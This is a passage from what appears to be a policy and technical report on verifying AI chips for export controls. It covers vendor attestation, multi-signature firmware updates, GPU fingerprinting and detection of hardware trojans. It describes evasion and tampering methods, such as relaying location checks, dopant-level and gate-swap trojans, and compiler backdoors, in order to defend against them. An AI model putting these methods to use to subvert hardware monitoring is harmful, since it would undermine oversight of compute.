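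The location estimates are also coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal at the speed of light covers 20 miles and back in roughly 0.2 milliseconds, so small delays in network equipment affect the estimate. Some data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore, so the method may not show which country a chip is in. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company can rent GPUs in a permitted country without moving any hardware.

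Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, can send readings but can't prove their identity through this service. NVIDIA has not said when the new requirement starts or which chips it covers. It also hasn't given a figure for its total installed base, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its GPUs the 100,000 represent. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

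The requirement also weakens part of NVIDIA's earlier defence, because a neocloud outside the United States can no longer refuse the software and keep buying. The software is still neither secret nor a kill switch. Some sellers don't mind the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who would gladly install the free tool if it helped customers get export approval.

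NVIDIA also announced that it is setting up a national security team, with staff who previously worked in government, that will work with the American intelligence community. Regulators in Beijing are likely to pay more attention to this part of the announcement. A company can have good reasons for such a team when smugglers are stealing its products, but a rival state that already treats NVIDIA as part of the American coalition would see the team as confirmation of that view.

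### How much NVIDIA knows about its own chips

Even a vendor that wants to help may know little about where its products go. On 3 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing its chips had been smuggled into China. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* summarises his explanation. NVIDIA sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers for sale to data centres and cloud companies. It requires its direct customers to obey the export rules but knows very little about what happens further along the supply chain.

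NVIDIA inspects some sites. It visited a data centre in Malaysia in connection with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, and suspended shipments after it was not allowed to open certain boxes. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, NVIDIA's general counsel put Megaspeed on the company's no-sell list in June 2025, but Huang said in an interview that November that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He told the senators that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that NVIDIA still has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that both the company and the Justice Department are investigating.

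"We found no diversion" is weak evidence when a customer has blocked part of the inspection, and a verifier who heard only the public statement could not have known about the refusal. The episode doesn't show that NVIDIA hid anything, but a vendor in a verification scheme should have to report refused inspections and missing data to the verifier, along with its conclusions.

NVIDIA's strongest response was to stop selling to the customer. That threat is effective against a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but much less effective against a buyer that already has the chips it needs.

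### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this cooperation into a legal duty by directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Foster and the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill in May 2025. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include the act in the final annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

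The mechanism need not be inside the chip. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allowed software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The final text may differ. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company that knew when to expect one could move incriminating items off-site beforehand.

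The March text gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a basic tracking mechanism, while the original bill had allowed 180 days. The department had two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic tracking might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030.

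Ordinary attestation gives a verifier no information about machines that don't respond. A provision in the March text would close this gap by requiring companies to notify the government whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when the chip stopped responding. Companies would have a reasonable time for checks or repairs before they had to give notice. They would also have to report signs of tampering.

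Genuine hardware failures would also produce many such reports. If 5% of 100,000 GPUs broke down each year and each repair took two weeks, about 190 would be offline at any given time. An investigator would have to distinguish stolen chips from broken ones, for example by asking the owner to return or show the broken parts.

The act would make the vendor's position explicit to a foreign prover. According to The Standard, chipmakers would have to track their advanced processors and tell the US government if they suspected that prohibited users had them. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee stated the political expectation more bluntly when he told NVIDIA that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As a result, the United States could reasonably rely more on NVIDIA, and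 a Chinese company would have to rely on it less.

The act as described would require chips to reveal diversion but not to shut down. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and someone would check that licence before a chip could connect. If Congress passed that bill, American law would require something close to the remote shutdown that Chinese regulators asked about in 2025.

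### Letting the vendor run the checks

The best argument for relying on the vendor is speed. NVIDIA can extend Fleet Intelligence to more customers now, whereas Petrie and Aarne expect even an easy retrofit of an independent monitor to take two to four years. Only the vendor knows the secret parts of the design, can sign a fix when researchers find a flaw, and can check a chip's identity against production records. A regulator starting from nothing would need years to build the same knowledge.

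A large vendor also risks losing business if researchers catch it certifying false reports, because customers who use attestation to protect their own data would have reason to leave. This risk makes vendor-run checks fairly attractive for a domestic regulator, especially if the prover is too small a customer for the vendor to risk a scandal over.

The first objection to trusting the vendor is its conflict of interest, since it earns money from the customers it is supposed to police. Its reputation is an effective safeguard only if outsiders can see the evidence, and there may be no such outsiders when the same company makes the chip, lists the good firmware and issues the verdict. One stolen key or secret order can then corrupt every result. The verification service also gathers a detailed record of other companies' AI work, so both the harm from a breach and the temptation to use the data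 grow as more customers join.

Baker and colleagues think that built-in chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examine, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. Their proposal has five other layers of verification, including network taps, power sensors, interviews and whistleblower programmes. An exporting government could use some of these to test NVIDIA's results. If Fleet Intelligence shows 5,000 GPUs in a Malaysian data centre, inspectors can count them on a day they choose, and a meter on the building's supply can show whether the GPUs are drawing the expected power. China could not rely on the vendor's "pass" to check an American laboratory, because the American side would control both the laboratory and the vendor. China would need the count and the power readings from equipment that its own experts had examined.

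## Dividing the vendor's powers

A vendor that writes a chip's firmware and also decides which firmware counts as genuine can install a false meter without anyone else's agreement. The parties may still need the vendor to write the firmware, because nobody else knows the chip as well, but they can require others to sign it too before the chip will run it. They can limit most of the vendor's other powers in a similar way. The checking service is the simplest to handle, because each party can run the checks on its own computers.

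### Several signatures on each update

Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Suppose the parties are the vendor, the United States, China, Switzerland and Brazil, and at least three must sign. The processor stores all five public keys. When an update arrives, it hashes the file and checks each signature against the claimed signer's key. It ignores signatures from unknown parties and counts each party only once, so that one party can't supply all three signatures. It installs the update once it has three valid signatures.

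In general, k parties can approve an update and n − k + 1 can block one. A higher k makes it harder to install a bad update but easier to delay an urgent patch. The table assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, that each party has a 90% chance of reviewing and signing a patch within a day, and that the parties' failures are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that a patch has enough signatures within a day |
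|---|---|---|
| The vendor's alone | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring three of five signatures looks better than relying on the vendor alone on both counts, but it is doubtful that the signers would be independent under a treaty. If Washington can order the vendor to sign, the American side has two signatures and needs only one more to install an update on Chinese chips. China would probably insist that its own signature be compulsory for those chips, but that would also let it block a patch for a flaw it was exploiting. The verifier could respond by rejecting attestations from the flawed version, which doesn't require anyone's signature.

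Petrie and Aarne suggest setting different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a parameter within an agreed range might require fewer signatures. An update can also change who may sign future updates. Under a plain three-of-five rule, three signers could remove the other two, so changes to the list of signers should require the highest threshold.

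Extra signatures are useful only if the signers examine what they sign. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) warns that someone might get an employee of the chip manufacturer to introduce a backdoor. If the other parties sign the resulting file without having their own engineers read the code, they approve the backdoor along with it.

Chips already on the market usually check for one vendor signature and can't count to three. Cryptographers have a method for these, called a threshold signature, which splits a single signing key among several holders. Write d for the private key, and choose two random numbers a and b. The holders receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of

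f(x) = d + a·x + b·x²

with the arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime. Any three values determine the curve and therefore d = f(0), but two values reveal nothing about d. In a threshold signature, three holders each compute part of the signature and combine the parts without ever reassembling d. The chip receives an ordinary signature. However, a vendor that splits an existing key has already held the whole key, and it can't prove that it destroyed every copy. The parties can avoid this problem on new chips by generating the key jointly from the start.

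The parties also have to decide whether updates are compulsory. For verification they can be voluntary, because the attestation shows which version is running. To enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne would have each chip require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest version allowed to run. With three-month licences, an operator can ignore an update for up to three months. If the chip measures the licence period in clock cycles instead of time, the operator can save cycles for later by leaving the chip idle. The licensing key also needs several holders.

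A prover might want a guarantee that no majority can ever disable its chips completely. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback version that runs the chip at reduced performance and that nobody can revoke. If the fallback has a security flaw, however, nobody can patch it without the chip owner's cooperation.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, already uses a two-party version of this rule. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification requires both the vendor and the device's owner to sign Caliptra's firmware.

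According to CHIPS Alliance, the start-up code first hashes the vendor's lists of public keys and compares the result with a hash stored in the chip's fuses. It confirms that the vendor key in use is listed and that nobody has revoked it by burning another fuse. It then checks the owner's keys against a separate stored hash. Finally, it checks both parties' signatures on a header, which a chain of hashes links to the rest of the firmware. Each party signs once with ECDSA and once with a post-quantum algorithm, so someone who could break only ECDSA still couldn't forge an update.

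Requiring the owner's signature lets the owner block firmware only if the chip stores a hash of the owner's key, and storing one is optional. Without that hash, the chip takes the owner's key from the firmware package, so whoever assembles the package can substitute another key. A remote verifier can notice the substitution because the attestation covers the owner's key, but the firmware will still run.

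In compute verification, the owner is usually the prover. Because updates need the owner's signature, the prover can refuse one that the vendor has targeted at it, such as an update that copies model weights out of memory. But the rule doesn't protect the verifier if the vendor and the prover collude, because together they hold both keys. To prevent this, the verifier would have to hold the owner's key alone or share it with the prover.

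Burning the hash of an owner's key into fuses is permanent, which is inconvenient if the chip is later sold. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes an alternative that keeps the owner's keys in ordinary flash memory. The chip authenticates this record with a key computed as

record key = KDF(chip's secret, number of fuses burned)

The chip burns one more fuse each time an owner locks or unlocks it. This changes the record key, so a former owner can't regain control by copying an old record back into memory. But the vendor has an override key for rescuing chips after a catastrophic failure, which the document calls the "highest privilege key in the system". A chip meant for rival states would have to omit this key or divide it among several holders.

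OpenTitan has a draft specification for transferring a chip to a new owner "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". The current owner signs an unlock command containing a fresh random number from the chip. The command can allow any new owner or only the one with a specified public key. The new owner then writes its own keys and settings to a spare page of memory and installs firmware signed with one of those keys. If the firmware starts correctly, the new owner signs an activation command and the chip locks. If the new firmware doesn't start, the chip goes back to the previous firmware and settings.

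OpenTitan suggests that an owner could keep its main key offline and require several people to approve each use. Two states could jointly own a monitoring device this way. The manufacturer would still have some control. A chip left without a valid owner needs help from the company that configured it. According to OpenTitan documents in the repository of Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project, the manufacturer's keys also certify the physical device, its early start-up code and the owner's identity key.

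### Giving the verifier the approval key

Baker and colleagues suggest going further if the verifier doesn't trust the vendor. They write that it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and thereby transfer its authority over firmware approval to a chosen verifier.

They don't give a procedure, but Caliptra shows what one might involve. A Caliptra chip can list up to four ECDSA keys for the vendor, with fuses that can disable them individually, and has a similar list for post-quantum keys. If the verifier's keys were on both lists and the parties disabled all the others, only the verifier could give the vendor's approval. The fuses fix the lists during manufacture, though, so the verifier's keys would have to be added before the chip left the factory.

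Under this arrangement, the verifier gains the vendor's power to install spying firmware. A company might accept that from a domestic regulator it can take to court, but a state is unlikely to accept it from a rival. Requiring the prover's signature as well would help, because the vendor could then write an update but not install it, and neither state could install one alone. However, either state could also delay a repair.

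### Separate lists of device keys

A verifier normally relies on the vendor's certificate to know that a key belongs to a real chip. Parties that can watch the chips being made can record the keys themselves instead. As each device generates its key pair, inspectors from each side copy the public key and serial number into their own table. Each side then checks attestations against its own table and ignores the vendor's certificate. The vendor can no longer certify a key stored on a laptop and have it accepted, or make a sound chip fail by revoking its certificate. A million ECDSA P-384 public keys take up only 96 megabytes, so the tables are easy to store.

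The two tables also protect the parties from each other, because neither party can secretly add or delete a device in the other's table. If the prover claims that a device is genuine but the verifier's table doesn't list it, the two parties can look it up in the prover's table and the factory records, and then inspect the device.

A table of public keys doesn't help if the vendor or a thief has a copy of the factory secret from which a chip computes its private keys. Caliptra partly remedies this by letting the owner have a new chip permanently store fresh random data in one or both of two 16-byte slots when it arrives. The chip's new identity key depends on both these data and the factory secret, so a thief who has only the factory secret can't compute that key. The owner adds the new key to a list of accepted devices and from then on doesn't accept the factory identity as proof of any other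 key.

Rival states could each fill one slot, so computing the key would require the factory secret and both sides' data. They would need to enrol the chip in a room where nobody could intercept the messages, because someone who had stolen the factory secret could use the chip's original identity to sign a false new key. CHIPS Alliance also warns that the method fails if someone reads the fuses after the owner has filled the slots, for example while the chip is away for repair.

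### Public logs of firmware

A vendor that publishes sound firmware for most customers could still send one customer a secret version. A public append-only log makes this harder to hide. The vendor records each version's hash in the log, and verifiers or chips reject any version whose hash is missing. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

The log is a Merkle tree that grows only at one end, and its operator regularly signs and publishes the latest root. A few hashes connecting a version to the root prove that it is listed. Another short proof shows that a newer root still includes all the old entries, so the operator can't delete one unnoticed. But a dishonest operator could show one log to the prover and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the roots they receive and signing only those that match, if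 chips and verifiers require their signatures.

Apple has used a public log since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the user's own device. Apple logs the measurements of all the software that the service's production servers run. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers attesting to a logged version can read it. When it announced the service, Apple also promised to publish the software for outside inspection within 90 days of logging it.

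Ninety days would be too long to wait for publication in compute verification, because a training run could finish before anyone outside the vendor had read the firmware that counted the run's operations. The parties should require publication before the chip may run the firmware. A regulator, unlike Apple's users, has no data to withhold from a server that fails the check, so either the chip would need to check the log before installing an update, or the verifier would need to treat any unlisted version as a violation.

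A log can't show that the listed firmware is free of backdoors. The vendor could give every customer the same file, containing a hidden instruction that undercounts operations only on chips with certain serial numbers. The hash would be in the log, and only someone who analysed the code could find the instruction. A log also depends on the root of trust measuring firmware correctly. Apple designs its server chips, runs the servers and writes the software that checks them.

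The vendor's reference values are a related problem. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the prover work out their own values by jointly emulating a compliant start-up inside a confidential computing system, which would keep the prover's private code hidden from the verifier. Both parties would have to trust that system, so it shouldn't come from the vendor they are trying to check.

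### Recognising a GPU without the vendor's key

Some methods don't need the vendor's keys. *SAGE* (2022) uses timing to check what code a GPU is running. The checker sends a random number, and a program on the GPU uses it to compute a checksum of its own code. The program is written to run as fast as possible. If an attacker alters the code, the program needs extra instructions to produce the checksum the original would have given. If the original takes one second and the extra instructions add 5%, the altered program's answer arrives 50 milliseconds late.

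This method needs no secret in the GPU, so there is no key to steal. But the prover may be able to hide the delay by overclocking the GPU, substituting a faster one, or finding a quicker way to compute the checksum. SAGE also puts the checker in an Intel SGX enclave on the same server so that network delays don't affect the timing, but this brings back the weaknesses of a CPU TEE. Timing can show which code ran, but not which individual GPU ran it.

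Researchers use small manufacturing differences to identify individual chips. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use such differences in GPUs to tell apart devices that earlier tracking methods could not. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) applies the idea to AI chips. In its method, the GPU's processing units race to increment a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and is recorded as the fingerprint.

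A decoy could store a fixed fingerprint and send it back. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a number called a seed, which determines which threads compete and how long each waits. Before the chips are sold, the verifier records their fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later it sends a seed it has not used before and compares the chip's answer with its records. If the correct answer also arrives quickly enough, the chip must be nearby.

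The experiment used 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, rented through a cloud marketplace, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, for 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the register and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%.

At the lower end of that interval, a check of 100,000 GPUs would misidentify 1,500. In a larger fleet, two chips are also more likely to resemble each other by chance, since 24 GPUs form only 276 pairs and 100,000 form about five billion. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip as the number of chips grows. They haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay stable through transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use.

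Registering enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take almost 12 hours per GPU, because each of the 1,826 seeds needs eight recorded runs of about 2.9 seconds. Each party should do this with its own secret seeds. If the vendor did it for everyone, it would know all the correct answers and could pass them to a prover.

The length of each run also makes it harder to establish the chip's location. If the prover found a way to run the function 1% faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel an extra 4,350 kilometres each way. The prover also owns the chip, so in a year it could run the function nearly 11 million times and use the answers to build a model that predicts the rest. Tee and Happel recognise both dangers and call for repeated attempts to break the method. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that a prover that had defeated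 the known ones couldn't be sure which one the next challenge would use.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, the timings typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. They also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy. These are different products with different numbers of processing units, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, but it does suggest that a customer can detect a substituted model. On a B200, for example, the timings revealed two halves of 74 units each, with a 30-cycle delay for reaching memory in the other half.

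Alpay and Alpay tested five GPUs and located some of the machines by timing signals from computers at known positions. They used 169 such computers to place the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested. The error was up to 270 kilometres for a V100, which had fewer reliable reference computers nearby. In another test, the tightest limit on the location of a machine in Sofia was a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and timing alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

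Because the signals timed the server's network port, not the GPU, a prover could put a relay at the declared address and keep the GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this because the relay doesn't have the right GPU. But their memory map is meant to stay the same between measurements, so a relay might be able to return a stored copy. They describe the method as suitable for cooperative hosts but not tamper-proof.

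For now, these methods are useful for catching a careless reseller or giving a regulator a second reason to inspect a suspicious machine. They are too weak to replace keys when the adversary is a state that can study its own chips for years.

### The vendor's silicon

Even if the parties adopt all of these measures, the vendor designs the circuits that carry them out. A boot ROM could check for three signatures in every test but also accept firmware signed with a secret fourth key. A chip could store both sides' random data but compute its identity key without using that data. Baker and colleagues warn that even an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, included in the chip but not properly connected to the rest of it.

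Fingerprints don't remove the need to trust the vendor either. Tee and Happel write that knowledge of a GPU's proprietary design would greatly help researchers test their method. The same knowledge would help someone simulate the chip, so a vendor working with the prover would be well placed to forge the chip's fingerprint.

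## Checking that the chip and its code match the published design

If a vendor published its designs, auditors could look for a secret fourth key or a root of trust that isn't properly connected. But they would be reading source files, whereas the prover's data centre contains finished chips running compiled code. Many tools and companies are involved in turning the source files into chips and compiled code, and any of them could introduce a change after the audit.

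### From source code to firmware

Programmers write firmware as human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that the chip runs. A malicious compiler could add a backdoor. Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the compiler's source code doesn't rule this out.

A compiler is a program, and its developers usually compile each version with the one before. Thompson described a C compiler with two alterations. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only the attacker knew. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations to that version. The attacker could then delete the alterations from the source code, and the already compiled compiler would still pass them on to every later version. In compute verification, the target could be an operation counter.

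David A. Wheeler published a test for this attack in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose S is the compiler's source code, and A is the working compiler that its developers say they made by compiling S with itself. The tester takes an unrelated compiler T and produces two more programs:

B = S compiled with T
C = S compiled with B

A and B contain different machine code because T translates code differently. But if A hasn't been tampered with, both do what S describes, so they should translate S into the same file, and C should match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T doesn't, C will differ from A. T can have other faults, as long as it doesn't make the same alterations. In 2009 Wheeler used Intel's compiler to check a version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, and the files matched.

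The verifier also needs to know that the firmware on the chip came from the source code its experts read. Reproducible builds make this possible. Normally, two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because compilers insert dates and folder names or process files in varying order. Developers can remove these differences so that the same source and tools always produce the same bits. The prover and the verifier can then each compile the audited source, hash the result and compare the hash with the vendor's reference value. The vendor has to keep its signature separate from the file, because nobody else can reproduce it.

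If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted firmware, so the parties need Wheeler's test as well. They also need the source code. For proprietary GPU firmware, the vendor would have to let inspectors from both sides read and compile the source, perhaps in a guarded room.

### From the design to the chip

Checking a chip is much harder than checking its code, because nobody can hash a piece of silicon. Engineers describe the chip's circuits in a specialised programming language. Design software turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, which shows the shapes on every layer of the chip. The factory, or foundry, uses masks made from the layout to print those shapes onto silicon.

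| Step | Who could make a change | Possible change | How another party could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | The vendor's engineers | A counter that skips operations after a secret signal | Read the description or prove things about it |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Companies that sell ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers | A hidden function in a block the vendor can't read | Insist on readable source code |
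| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who tampers with the vendor's copy | Different gates from those in the description | Compare the netlist with the description, using another company's software |
| Transfer to the foundry | Anyone with access to the files | A few swapped gates | Sign the files and log access to them |
| Masks and fabrication | Mask makers and foundry staff | Altered gates, wiring or transistors | Photograph finished chips |
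| Packaging | The packaging plant | A different or additional chip in the package | Open or X-ray a sample |
| Testing | The testing company | Altered chips pass | Repeat the tests elsewhere |
| Loading of keys | The vendor or its contractor | Somebody keeps a copy of the keys | Have both parties watch |
| Shipping | Carriers, customs officers or intelligence services | A substituted device or an added part | Use seals and check each device's key on arrival |

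An attacker can tamper with a device during shipping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed implants. After a device arrives, its protection depends on the enclosure and the guards.

The parties can't easily avoid a supplier they distrust. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few companies dominate the chip supply chain, including NVIDIA in chip design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. Most are based in countries allied with the United States.

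Someone could also divert GPUs before they receive a monitor. Petrie and Aarne note that this is harder if the monitor is part of the GPU die, because the same mask prints both. If the monitor is a separate part, inspectors have to count both the GPUs leaving the factory and those with monitors attached.

### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It often stays inactive until a trigger occurs, such as a rare input, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need up to 585 years to find it.

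In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) rank the people who could insert a trojan. They consider the designer the most dangerous, because someone who knows the circuit can choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident. They give the highest score, 10, to a conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the company that integrates the licensed blocks. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores show only the order of the threats, not how many times worse one is than another.

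Rekhi and colleagues rank manufacturers lower partly because a manufacturer has to add circuits to a finished layout, which makes the trojan easier to detect. But in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Georg Becker and colleagues (2013) showed that an attacker could change a circuit's behaviour without adding circuits or moving wires, by altering only the doping, the small amounts of other elements that give transistors their electrical properties. In one example, a random-number generator still passed standard tests, but the attacker could predict its output. A device with such a generator might sign attestations with keys that the attacker can work out.

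An attacker can also swap gates. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tried this on layouts of Ibex, the small open-source processor that lowRISC checked with a mathematical proof. Replacing two gates in one version, or three in another, made the processor give every program the highest privileges. Software could then read secret keys or get around secure boot. The proof would not have caught this because it covers only the design. They didn't manufacture the chips. Their trojan was always active, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would have exposed it. Keeping it inactive until triggered would have meant changing many more gates.

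### Comparing chips with their layouts

A laboratory can look for such changes by photographing a chip's circuits and comparing them with the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a large public test from 2023. Puschner and colleagues had four finished chips and their original layouts. They couldn't alter the chips, so one member of the team secretly edited the layouts. The others ground and etched the chips, took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and looked for differences without knowing where the edits were.

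The researchers found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made groups of transistors that perform logical operations. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, made on a 28-nanometre process, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures in 2026. Their method compares the positions of vias, which are vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They averaged 50 examples of each kind of cell to get a clean reference pattern. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another, six on each chip.

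| Process | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright specks that the software mistook for vias. Using both methods should help, since they tend to fail for different reasons.

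Finding all 24 changes is encouraging, but it would happen about one time in 20 even if the true detection rate were only 88%. A skilled attacker would also choose replacements that looked especially like the originals, which the 2023 team hadn't done. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such look-alikes and found pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns, including five pairs at 28 nanometres, one at 40 and one at 90. Most reverse a signal, turning a 1 into a 0. A sharper picture of the vias wouldn't help tell the paired cells apart, because the vias are in the same positions.

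Anyone designing a monitor for a treaty should address this problem before manufacture by having the design software avoid every cell type that has a look-alike. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of those cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. For the 28-nanometre version of Ibex, avoiding nine cell types increased the area by only 0.013% and power use by only 0.022%.

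Detecting doping changes requires a different kind of imaging. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of the doping across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive.

### Out of reach at the leading edge

The newest of these comparisons stops at 28 nanometres, a process that foundries introduced around 2010. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs use a process in TSMC's 5-nanometre family. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that published work on chips mostly covers processes from 180 to 28 nanometres. Only four papers dealt with FinFETs, the upright transistors that most advanced chips have used since about 2012, and none dealt with the newer gate-all-around transistors. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but a treaty partner can't rely on a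 method that the other side keeps secret.

Smaller features take much longer to photograph. A 2021 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis estimates that scanning one square millimetre of one layer of a 14-nanometre chip would take 29 days and produce 1.25 terabytes of images. NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so at that rate a single microscope would need about 65 years to scan one layer. A monitor of one square millimetre with 12 layers would take less than a year.

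X-rays can show all of a chip's layers without removing them one by one. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes 3D images of a commercial chip at 4-nanometre resolution. The sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the X-ray source might reduce to one. Even at one hour per sample, imaging an H100 in pieces of that size would take thousands of years. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that X-ray methods with such fine resolution are too slow for large-scale inspection.

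A related technique can image flat chips without cutting out a sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Both techniques need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), the industry still has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nanometres.

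Researchers are also trying to make layouts harder to alter. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers strengthened 7-nanometre layouts while three experts looked for ways to insert trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some openings for trojans.

Inspectors currently can't check a whole leading-edge GPU or a monitor built into its die. They have a much better chance of checking a separate monitor chip made on a 65- or 90-nanometre process from cell types that don't look alike. Such a chip would probably be too slow to repeat much of a GPU's work, but it could hash data, compare results and sign reports.

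### How many chips to destroy

Detailed imaging usually destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests a cut-and-choose procedure, like the one Aumann and Lindell use for garbled circuits. The manufacturer delivers a batch, the inspectors choose chips at random and destroy them, and the parties use the remaining chips if the sample passes inspection. The manufacturer must not know which chips the inspectors will choose, and someone must guard the whole batch until the inspection is finished.

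The odds of finding an altered chip are much the same as for spot checks on computation, but somewhat better in a large sample because inspectors never pick the same chip twice. If 10 of 10,000 chips are altered, inspectors who destroy 300 have a 26% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, they have to destroy about 2,600, which would be worth $78 million at $30,000 per chip. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, inspectors have to destroy about 5,200 chips for a 95% chance.

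No laboratory could photograph thousands of GPUs in this detail. If inspectors examined five chips, they would have a 0.5% chance of finding one of the 10. Sampling is therefore much more practical for small, cheap monitors. Even then, inspectors would probably need to use a quick test on most of the sample and the electron microscope on a few chips.

A large GPU takes up most of a mask, so an attacker who alters the mask changes every chip it prints. Examining one chip is then enough if the laboratory can see the alteration. If it can't, examining the entire batch wouldn't help. A mask for a small monitoring chip, however, may hold 50 copies of the design. An attacker who alters only one copy affects 2% of the chips, so inspectors should examine a chip from every position on the mask. They should also examine chips from different production dates, because the foundry could switch to a second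 set of masks after the inspection.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

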